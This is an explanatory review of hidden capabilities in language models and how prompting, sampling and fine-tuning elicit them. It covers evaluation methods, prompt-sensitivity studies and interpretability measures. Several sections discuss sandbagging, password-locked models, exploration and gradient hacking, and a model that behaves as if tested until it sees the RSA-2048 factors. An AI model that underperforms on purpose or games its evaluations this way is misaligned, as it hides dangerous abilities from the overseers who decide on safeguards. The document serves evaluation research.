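# Hidden capabilities in language models: what default outputs leave out, and how prompting and fine-tuning bring it to light

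## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

A hidden capability is an ability that a language model has but its testers do not know how to bring out. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots and coding assistants run on one. Developers usually test a model by giving it a set of tasks and counting the right answers, but this count can understate what the model can do.

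Underestimating a model's abilities matters most when those abilities are dangerous. AI companies test new models for skills such as helping to build a biological weapon, and use the results to help decide which safeguards to add before release. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that an underestimate could lead to a dangerous model being released with too few safeguards. Observing more of the model's ordinary answers does not obviously help, because an observer may learn to predict those answers and still not know what the model would produce after a different prompt or an hour of further training.

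### From a prompt to an answer

The text that a user sends to a model is the prompt. A component called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model proper is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. It takes the list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

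$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. If the vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to about 87%.

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or always takes the most likely one in greedy decoding. It adds the token to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. So an answer is one of many possible ones, and the same prompt can yield a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

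Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the scoring function as "the model". They treat the tokenizer, the sampling method and the prompt as background conditions of the test, like the lighting in a room where someone is judging antique vases. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, but it affects how to interpret test results. Under their definition, if a new prompt doubles the score while the weights stay the same, the evaluator has learned something about the existing model rather than built a new one.

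Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to give the token that actually comes next a higher probability. They usually measure error as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is one bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half and three bits if it gave one eighth. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Given a question, it continues the text as a web page might, perhaps with more questions. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) gives the familiar example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which attracted little public interest, whereas ChatGPT, its fine-tuned version, attracted a great deal.

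Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are worked answers to tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike SFT, RL doesn't need someone who can write a good answer, only a way to recognise one. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers get a growing share of their improvements from such training after pretraining.

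### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give three definitions that they call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. The capability is *hidden* from a person or organisation if a prompt that brings it out exists but that party does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but not from a developer who knows the right prompt.

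Their example of a reasonable prompt for translating single words from French into English is one that asks the model to imitate a professional translator. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary would be unreasonable, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

In an example from Harding and Sharadin, the user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has not done the addition. Their check is to change 23 to 24 and see whether the output changes. This catches the planted answer but would not catch a prompt that supplies a dictionary, because a model that looks words up does respond to a change of word. How much help a prompt may give before it counts as supplying the ability remains a matter of judgement, as the quotation marks around "reasonable" in the definition indicate.

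*The Master Key Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a model as having an ability only if its performance beats a baseline on average across a range of prompts and survives small changes of wording. A model that answers well only after one peculiar phrase fails that test, though it has the ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. The paper calls such an ability "latent" if prompting or directly adjusting the network's internal state can bring it out, and calls an ability "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

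Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their definition covers only what someone could extract by prompting the model. It leaves out abilities that no known kind of prompt reaches but that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Anyone who holds the weights, or whom the developer allows to fine-tune the model, could exploit those abilities. For many purposes a second, wider sense is therefore more useful, in which a capability is hidden if the model performs well after an amount of fine-tuning too small to have taught the capability. This sense is hard to apply because researchers are still working out how to tell whether fine-tuning elicited an old ability or taught a new one.

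Such abilities do seem to exist, at least in small models. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The researchers could get the right picture by directly altering the network's internal state well before the generators produced it on request. These are toy systems, and the researchers only hypothesize that the same holds for large models.

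Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in linguistics long before, between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. The sentence "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" follows the rules of English, but people stumble over it, and the usual explanation is that their working memory runs out. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that nothing suggests more time or memory would change how current language models handle such sentences. That may well be right about memory, but the same weights still score differently under different prompts.

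### Why it is hard to show that an ability is missing

An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but showing that the model lacks it would require ruling out every such prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible fifty-token prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, even before varying the sampling, the tools or the training, so a failed search doesn't show that the capability is absent.

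A single success is not enough to show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it will produce any answer, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. To count as having a capability, a model has to succeed reliably across many tasks under the favourable conditions.

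In practice, evaluators accept something weaker than proof. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, aim to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further effort. Evaluators first make a basic attempt at *elicitation*, which means using methods such as prompting, sampling, tools or fine-tuning to make a model show its full ability. They then read and sort the remaining failures. A failure is "spurious" if, for example, the software accidentally cut off the task instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. Evaluators should fix these problems and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. METR calls other failures "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. These have no obvious fix, and nobody knows whether more effort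 would help. There are also trade-offs, in which a fix for one kind of task worsens performance on another.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. This covers only what they know, but evaluators can't honestly claim much more. METR suggests that a second team then try to beat the result. It also described its sorting of failures as informed guesswork that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

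### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the score under the best known elicitation minus the score under the default set-up. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 programming problems with no added instructions, and it solves 30%. When the evaluator improves the prompt by asking for step-by-step reasoning and stating the required format, the score rises to 45%. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on eight worked solutions to other problems, keeps the better prompt, and gets 70%. The gap is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points, and the prompt alone accounts for 15 of them.

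The 30% result measures how the model performs under that prompt, and it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The 45% score supports the claim that the model has at least this much ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, as long as the new prompt gives no solutions away. Anyone who can send the model a message could get the same score. On 100 problems, however, chance alone gives the difference between two independent runs a standard error of nearly seven points, so a 15-point rise is suggestive rather than overwhelming evidence. If the evaluator tried forty prompts and reported the best score, part of the rise is also luck. To address this, METR's guidelines have evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and take the final score on another.

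The 70% figure shows what someone with fine-tuning access could get out of the model for very little money. That the model already had the ability is a further inference. If the problems are varied, the inference looks sound, because eight solutions cannot teach a programming language to a model that was never trained on one. But if all 100 problems can be solved with the same trick, the eight examples might well have taught it.

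None of the three figures is an upper limit on the model's ability. Another team might reach 85% next month, making the gap 55 points even though the model had not changed. For this reason, a companion report by METR (2024) describes adding a safety margin to test results to allow for later improvements, including those made by outsiders who have stolen the weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the idea to academic publishing, where slow publication and limited access to models can leave a similar gap between the abilities papers report and the abilities models have.

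### One low score, four explanations

Take the 30% again, and suppose that the evaluator knows nothing else.

The model may be *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. A company might want it to, much as Volkswagen hid the high emissions of its cars, an example Greenblatt and colleagues give. The purpose might also in some sense be the model's own, if training has left it with aims that its developers did not intend. Similar behaviour could also arise by mistake. Taylor and colleagues mention crude attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which may stop the model from showing the knowledge without removing it. Confirmed cases of deliberate sandbagging are hard to find, so researchers build stand-ins. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a coding model with seven billion parameters to imitate the poor answers of a model with one billion unless the prompt contains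 a password.

The wording of a prompt may also hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a test that opened that way would have scored those models too low. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models answer noticeably more questions correctly under at least one of several paraphrases than under the original wording. Some of that gain must be luck, because on a test with four options per question, random guessing gets at least one of five tries right 76% of the time.

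The form of the question can matter as much as its wording. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' grasp of a language both by reading the probabilities they assign and by asking them directly. For base versions of Google's Gemma 3 in the best-resourced languages, reading the probabilities gave an accuracy 0.473 higher than asking directly in the one-billion-parameter model, but only 0.070 higher in the 27-billion-parameter model. Asking the small model directly would therefore have missed much of what it had learned.

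A third possibility is that the prompt is fine and nobody is hiding anything, but a little training would still raise the score. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned their test models on a single correct demonstration. As they had hoped, this restored the full performance of the models they had built to underperform, but it also sometimes raised the scores of the harmless models they had included as decoys.

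The model may also be unable to do better. For example, the password-locked model learned to copy the poor answers of a small model. The two get similar scores, but the small model has no hidden ability, as far as anybody knows. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a dormant ability and an absent one can start from exactly the same score when the prompt contains no worked examples. If a better prompt fails to change the score, that doesn't settle much either, because in Taylor and colleagues' experiments prompting did not reliably restore the same models that one demonstration restored in full.

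## What predicting a model's outputs can and cannot establish

Someone who can predict a model's answers token by token would seem to know everything important about it, including what it can do. We call this inference the sufficiency argument.

Here, "prediction" means an observer's prediction of the model's tokens, not the model's prediction of human text. In both cases, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually appeared. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

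### The argument, premise by premise

1. A language model affects the world only through the tokens it produces.
2. So the important facts about a model are facts about which tokens it would produce in which circumstances.
3. An observer who predicts the model's tokens accurately knows which tokens it would produce in which circumstances.
4. Therefore that observer knows the important facts about the model.

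The first premise is close to true, because even a model that runs programs or sends emails does so by writing tokens that other software carries out. The second premise is also reasonable if "circumstances" covers everything that could happen to the model, including strange prompts and further training.

The problem is the premise about accuracy. An observer's accuracy is always measured in particular circumstances, which may not be the ones that matter.

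A related idea appears in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to work out what computations a network has learned. It defines understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". It is also reasonable to expect prediction and understanding to go together, because anyone who predicts a model to high precision across many kinds of prompt probably has to model the mechanisms that produce the tokens, at least implicitly. But this applies only to mechanisms that affect the tokens being predicted, and those tokens give no evidence about parts of the network that do nothing on those prompts.

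So how well the argument works depends on whether she can predict the model's outputs on typical prompts, on every possible prompt, or even after further training.

### Typical prompts

A password-locked model, like the one in the previous section, writes good code when the prompt contains a password and poor code otherwise. If the observer believes the model is simply bad at coding, she can still predict its outputs on prompts without the password as well as anyone could.

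Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the password. The model then writes a strong answer, and her account gives that answer a probability lower than the model's own by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. This costs her 50 nats. Averaged over all answers, the cost is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 50 = 0.00005 \text{ nats per answer.}$$

By comparison, if the model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 91%, an observer who predicts 90% loses about 0.0006 nats, more than ten times as much. Missing the strong ability entirely therefore adds very little to her average error.

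Donoway and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why fine-tuning on rare cases does little for a model's average score. A rule that saves $\Delta$ nats on a share $\pi$ of the inputs improves the average by about $\pi \cdot \Delta$, so even a large ability has little effect on the average if it applies to few enough prompts.

Collecting more ordinary prompts helps only slowly. In this example, 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including the password, and reaching a 95% chance would take about three million.

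*The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses two deliberately unrealistic cases to show how test results can mislead. One is a look-up table that contains only the right answers to the test questions, so it passes without having the ability being tested. The other is a model that recognises test questions and passes them to a weak component, but uses its full ability on everything else. Either could produce the results an evaluator sees, so drawing conclusions about other prompts requires a further assumption, which the essay says evaluators often leave unstated. That criticism seems fair, though nobody seriously thinks that a modern language model is a look-up table of the test set. It is harder to be sure that a model treats test questions like any others.

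A good reply to the password example is that averaging discards information a careful observer would keep. A single surprise of 50 nats is extraordinary, and an observer who looked at her worst errors rather than her mean error would investigate the first one.

Unlikely tokens can also reveal an ability when no password appears. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two models almost always answer a question wrongly, but one gives the right answer with a probability of 1% and the other with 0.01%. Their most likely answers are the same. If we draw 100 answers from each, however, the better model has a 63% chance of getting at least one right, against 1% for the other. An observer who mistook the better model for the worse one would incur an extra loss of about 0.036 nats per answer, which is still small but about 700 times the loss from missing the password. Someone who predicts the rare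 answers well therefore knows something about ability that the usual answers don't show.

This helps only to the extent that the model leaves such a trace. Training can make a good answer so unlikely that no realistic number of samples would include one.

Another remedy is to test the observer on different kinds of situation from those she learned from. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a team sees the results of one set of tests and then predicts the results of a separate set. If the second set is much broader, predicting it well is better evidence than a long record of predicting ordinary traffic. It is still evidence only about the kinds of situation that somebody thought to include.

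### Every possible prompt

If the observer can instead predict the model's output on every prompt that anyone could write, the password example is no longer a counterexample, because some of those prompts contain the password and she correctly predicts the strong answers. Her predictions cover every reasonable prompt, so they contain enough information to determine whether the model possesses a capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

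But nobody could confirm that she has this power, because there are far too many prompts to check. In practice, a tester would look for the prompts she is most likely to get wrong. This adversarial testing partly makes up for being unable to check every prompt. A tester who suspects a password can try likely phrases, odd formats and text that looks like real use, and will find a crude lock much sooner than random sampling would.

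A model might hide a capability until it sees a signal that no tester can fake. Evan Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. A model could behave as though it were being tested until it saw those two primes. It could check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the testers can't write a prompt that contains the right pair. More generally, some things are much easier to recognise than to produce, so a model that waits for a signal has an advantage over testers who have to fake it.

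A more basic problem is that someone can have a source of correct predictions without knowing what the model can do. A copy of the model perfectly predicts the model's greedy answer to every prompt. Evaluators usually have the model already, so they already have such a predictor, yet they still don't know the password. The sufficiency argument conflates having a device that gives the right answer when someone enters a prompt with knowing which prompt to enter.

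### Two networks with identical outputs

Even complete knowledge of a model's outputs would not settle what a little training could bring out. Here is a second illustration. Suppose a network contains two parts, each of which computes a score for every possible next token. The network combines them as

$$z = z_{\text{weak}} + g\,(z_{\text{strong}} - z_{\text{weak}}),$$

where $g$ is a single adjustable parameter that works like a gate. With $g = 0$ the strong part drops out, and the network gives exactly the outputs of a weak network on every prompt.

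On a question with two options, the probability of the right answer is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. If the weak part gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, its $d$ is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$. If the strong part gives it 0.9, its $d$ is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. Setting $g$ to 0.5 puts $d$ halfway between these values, at about 0.41, which makes the probability 0.6, while setting $g$ to 1 makes it 0.9.

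Next, fine-tune the network on this one question, with the correct option as the demonstration, and let the training change nothing except $g$. The gradient says how the loss changes as $g$ changes:

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial g} = -(1-p)(d_{\text{strong}} - d_{\text{weak}}) \approx -0.8 \times 3.58 \approx -2.87.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to $g$ is negative when training starts, even though the strong part has no effect on the output at that point. Raising $g$ therefore lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises $g$ from 0 to about 0.29 and the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.41. The second step raises that probability to about 0.60.

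In another network of the same design, the second part is a copy of the weak part. The difference between the parts is zero, so the gradient is also zero, and training $g$ leaves the probability at 0.2. Before training, the two networks gave every token the same probability on every prompt, so no amount of prompting could have distinguished them, even with a study of unlikely tokens.

The same gate applies to every question, so opening it on one question moves the network towards its strong answers on all the others. The gate is a single number, which could hardly store the answers to thousands of questions, so those answers must already have been in the strong part. Opening the gate therefore revealed an ability the network already had rather than teaching it a new one.

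The example shows only that identical outputs are compatible with very different abilities. In a real model, such a gate would probably involve many weights rather than one labelled dial, and would close imperfectly. Ordinary pretraining would tend to open it, because a part that predicts text better lowers the loss. A closed gate would need some special history, such as a developer training a strong model and then training it again to imitate a weak one. Researchers have used small fine-tuning experiments to measure how few parameters are enough to raise a real model's score.

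### After further training

The observer can rescue the argument by also predicting what the model would do after any further training. She would then see that the two networks differ after the first training step. But she can't learn to predict this from their earlier outputs, because those were identical. She has to run the training or learn something about the networks' internals.

Sharkey and colleagues list this kind of forecast, about which abilities better prompting or fine-tuning could bring out in a model, among their field's open problems. They cite evidence that fine-tuning improves performance mainly by strengthening a network's existing circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation. They also cite work in which fine-tuning masked an ability of the base model and simple changes restored it. These findings make the gate seem less far-fetched, but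 they don't show how often anything like it occurs.

One might hope to predict the effect of training a model without training it. *Training model to predict its own generalization* starts from the idea that examples in a prompt affect a model somewhat as fine-tuning on them would. The paper reports that its method has not been validated on truly hard cases. The gated network would be a very hard case, because no prompt changes $g$, however many examples it contains.

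A forecaster also has to allow for how much a single example can change a model's outputs. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, among them "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a model can produce all of them, one demonstration is enough to show it which kind is wanted. If a model can already follow each of 1,024 equally likely rules and exactly one fits the example, the example removes ten bits of uncertainty about which rule to use.

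The choice of training data also affects what fine-tuning reveals. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned a model to link two behaviours, then fine-tuned it again on one of them. The other behaviour appeared in 49% to 93% of cases. When the second round of training instead used a different behaviour that the same questions could have drawn out, the linked behaviour appeared in 0% to 10% of cases. Both behaviours were dispositions, such as discouraging friendships, rather than skills, so the result bears on hidden abilities only by analogy. It does show that one fine-tuning run with no effect is weak evidence that nothing is there, because an evaluator who chose the wrong training data would have seen almost no sign of the link.

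### Which tests can be trusted

Hubinger mainly examines what an evaluator has to assume before trusting a test. He separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. He then considers four ways of testing.

An evaluator who only prompts a model has to assume that it isn't gaming the test. Prompting doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that recognises the test can give whatever answer benefits the model. Hubinger does not expect such tests to be reliable for more advanced models.

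Reinforcement learning on the task itself is harder to game, because training strengthens successful answers. But it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If the task is to set up rented computers and train other models on them, and the model never does this successfully, there is nothing to reward and the score stays low. Gaming the training this way is called exploration hacking. A partial remedy is to fine-tune the model on weak human examples first, then use reinforcement learning to look for better answers. This works as long as the model can't tell which tasks are too hard for humans to demonstrate.

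Hubinger puts more trust in supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same source as the test. For example, an evaluator might split a set of questions at random, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other. The model's behavior doesn't affect which answers it is trained on. To keep performing poorly, it would need gradient hacking, which means arranging its own processing so that training doesn't change it as intended. This seems to require detailed knowledge of how changes to its weights would affect it. Hubinger therefore expects such tests to remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability, except where a model can edit its own weights or keep a record of commitments to itself.

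His fourth kind of test would measure how well people understand the model. He names the key assumption behind each of the other kinds, but for this one he writes only three question marks. His earlier post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* considers scoring people on how well they predict a model's behaviour in new situations. This is appealing because the dangerous cases are also new situations. But success on harmless cases may not carry over to dangerous ones, and if a model misbehaves only when it sees something like the factors of RSA-2048, nobody has a chance to check predictions about that case.

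The ranking fits the gated network well. The network would look weak in every test that used prompts alone, but supervised fine-tuning on a single question would start to reveal what it can do. However, Hubinger supports the ranking with reasoning about how training works, not with measurements. His preferred method also needs good demonstrations, which may not exist for tasks where models outperform people. And because fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities, a high score afterwards may overstate what the model could do before, though overestimating is the safer error when screening for danger.

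### Abilities that nobody can reach

A sceptic might say that a hidden ability makes no practical difference if nobody can get at it. Suppose a model writes excellent malware only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows. Its users are then in the same position as the users of a model that can't write malware at all, and an observer who thinks the model is weak will not go wrong by acting on that belief.

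This is correct, but few abilities are out of everyone's reach. Someone who builds this kind of lock can multiply two large primes and keep the factors, so that only they can open it. Customers who can only send prompts can't unlock the gated network, but a thief with the weights could, and so could anyone if the developer published them. The developer might even open the gate by accident in the next routine round of training. So before dismissing a hidden ability, an evaluator needs to know who has what kind of access and how much effort they would need, neither of which can be learned from the model's ordinary outputs.

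### Explanations scored by recovered loss

Researchers who look inside networks meet the same difficulty when they score their explanations by *loss recovered*. They propose an account of what some part of a network does, replace the part with something that behaves as the account says, and run the network on ordinary text. Then they compare three losses:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{knocked out}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{knocked out}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

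The loss here is the network's own error in predicting text. Researchers often knock out a part by replacing its output with that output's average, which is called mean ablation. If the loss is 10 nats per token with the part knocked out, 2 with it intact and 2.8 under the explanation, the explanation recovers 7.2 of the 8-nat difference, or 90%.

An explanation could score very well without covering anything that makes a large model clever, because most of the loss on ordinary text comes from things that even small models handle, such as grammar and common phrases. Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated how high the score would need to be in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). One participant said that GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny model, is already most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale. Greenblatt suggested a threshold of 99%. The argument for such a high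 threshold was that explaining less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance amounts to falling back to GPT-3.5, though this was a rough estimate that still needed checking.

Results at the time fell far short of this. In the best example in the dialogue, an explanation of one small component of GPT-2 Small recovered 77% of the loss, or 30% to 40% in a stricter version. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wrote in the comments that such work doesn't reach 99% even on selected pieces of behaviour unless the explanation stops being simple.

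Another participant thought 99% was too demanding. Replacing a component can disrupt the rest of the network, so some of the missing performance may come from a poor replacement rather than a wrong explanation. Much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may also lie in a few crucial places where one is right and the other is wrong. Both points are plausible, but the second is also a reason to distrust the measure, because an average over all text is a bad way to find important differences that are concentrated in a few places.

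A better measure might be performance on tasks where the larger model does clearly better. In the dialogue's hypothetical example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, so an explanation that solved 40% would have to include some of what the larger model adds. Another option is to convert the loss into the amount of training that would produce it. Sharkey and colleagues report such a figure for a sparse dictionary, which approximates a network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. When researchers inserted a dictionary with 16 million entries into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

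Hidden abilities are even harder to detect this way. Suppose an explanation of the password-locked model is perfect except that it omits the password, and this omission again adds 0.00005 nats to the loss per answer. If answers are 100 tokens long and the other losses are as in the example above, the explanation recovers more than 99.99999% of the loss. In the gated network, an explanation that leaves out the strong part recovers 100%, so a method that keeps only the components whose removal raises the loss would discard that part.

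Looking inside the model can still help, because a researcher can turn $g$ up to 1 as well as remove parts, and the improved answers would expose the ability at once. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require real knowledge of a network's structure, such as predicting the results of these interventions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* trains an assistant to compress a network's internal activity into a short list of concepts and to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list. If those questions concern only ordinary behaviour, training does not reward the assistant for listing a strong part that is idle.

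Early results also suggest that access to a network's internals does not automatically improve predictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Models trained on the same kind of data did learn to predict the effects of prompt edits in settings they had not trained on. A model trained this way might well help to find a password, but it would not find the gate, because the gated network answers every edited prompt as a weak network would.

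## Experiments that change only the prompt, the sampling or the tools

Researchers can often raise a model's score by changing the prompt, the sampling method, or the software around the model, while leaving its weights unchanged. If the change gives no answers away, the higher score shows an ability the model already had. These experiments also show how much of a low score can come from the test rather than the model.

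### Early results on prompting

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved from 17.7% to 78.7% accuracy on one set of problems. The sentence contains no arithmetic, so it can't have supplied the ability. It probably helped because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and writing out the steps spreads a hard problem over many tokens.

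*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) got a similar effect by changing only the decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most likely first token, which often begins an answer with no reasoning. Some less likely first tokens lead to a worked solution instead, and a program that generates a continuation from several of them can find one.

Prompt layout also affects accuracy, though it shouldn't. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they tested ten randomly chosen plausible layouts with the same worked examples and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B,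 an open-weight model from Meta. For most of these results, the researchers checked which permitted option had the highest probability, so a model could not lose marks for writing the right answer in the wrong form.

No layout was good for every model, so an evaluator can't choose one and use it for all of them. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

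Later papers report differences of a similar size. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart. The model scored only 9.38% with the worst prompt, so an evaluator who chose that prompt would have thought the model could barely do the task.

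### Newer models

Most of those results come from older models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, alongside six open-weight ones. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, using changes such as typos, padding with quotation marks or newlines, added context and paraphrases. For each group of alterations, they measured how far the score dropped from the clean prompt to the worst altered one.

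Typos and other changes to words lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, lost 7.5 points, so the commercial models were not clearly more robust to these changes. Padding had much less effect on them, lowering GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Claude's by 1.9, compared with 21.6 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might have made it more robust.

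Most of these drops don't measure hidden ability. They measure the loss from the default prompt to a worse one, whereas the elicitation gap is the gain from the default prompt to the best one. The paper also lists the difference between the best and worst prompts in each group, and subtracting the drop from that difference gives the best prompt's improvement over the clean prompt. Averaged over the four groups, the best alteration beat the clean prompt by only 0.4 points for Claude and 0.2 for GPT-5, and by no more than 1.3 for any open-weight model. So on these tests, small changes of wording brought out very little ability that the clean prompt had missed. However, the alterations were mostly noise, and a prompt designed to help might have done better.

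Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the alteration. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term of the sum measures differences between questions, and the second measures changes within a question as the prompt varies. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all four versions of a prompt and another under two of the four. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the questions and 0.125 from the prompts, so the prompts account for two thirds of the variance.

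The prompts' share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of that share is sampling randomness, and they treat their figures as upper bounds. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but reduced the average loss caused by three kinds of word-level damage only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

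A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This matters more for leaderboards than for finding dangerous abilities, since safety evaluators mostly want to know how well each model can do rather than which comes first.

### Who seems to be asking

The prompt also contains clues about the user. Perez and colleagues found that the models they tested gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated. On the internet, naive questions probably get poor answers more often than expert questions do, and a model that learned to continue such text could reproduce this pattern without intending to mislead anyone. Training on human ratings might add to the effect if raters reward answers that agree with what the user seems to believe.

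*Brittlebench* offers only indirect evidence about the effect of a user's apparent education. One group of alterations added personas, emotional phrases or explanations to the question, and the worst of them lowered GPT-5's score by 4.75 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.56 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 14.8. The text around a question therefore still affects newer models, but the group mixes several kinds of addition, and the averages don't separate out the effect of apparent education. An evaluator who wants to measure that effect should ask the same questions in the voices of several kinds of user.

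### Random seeds, decoding and hardware

Scores can vary a lot even when the prompt is fixed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They ran each test 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers a program uses to start generating its random draws. The standard deviation across runs was 5 to 15 percentage points.

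Much of this comes from how small the tests are. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points through luck alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

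Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures tended to give the best scores. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, moved average scores by up to 8 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Tiny differences in how processors round numbers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

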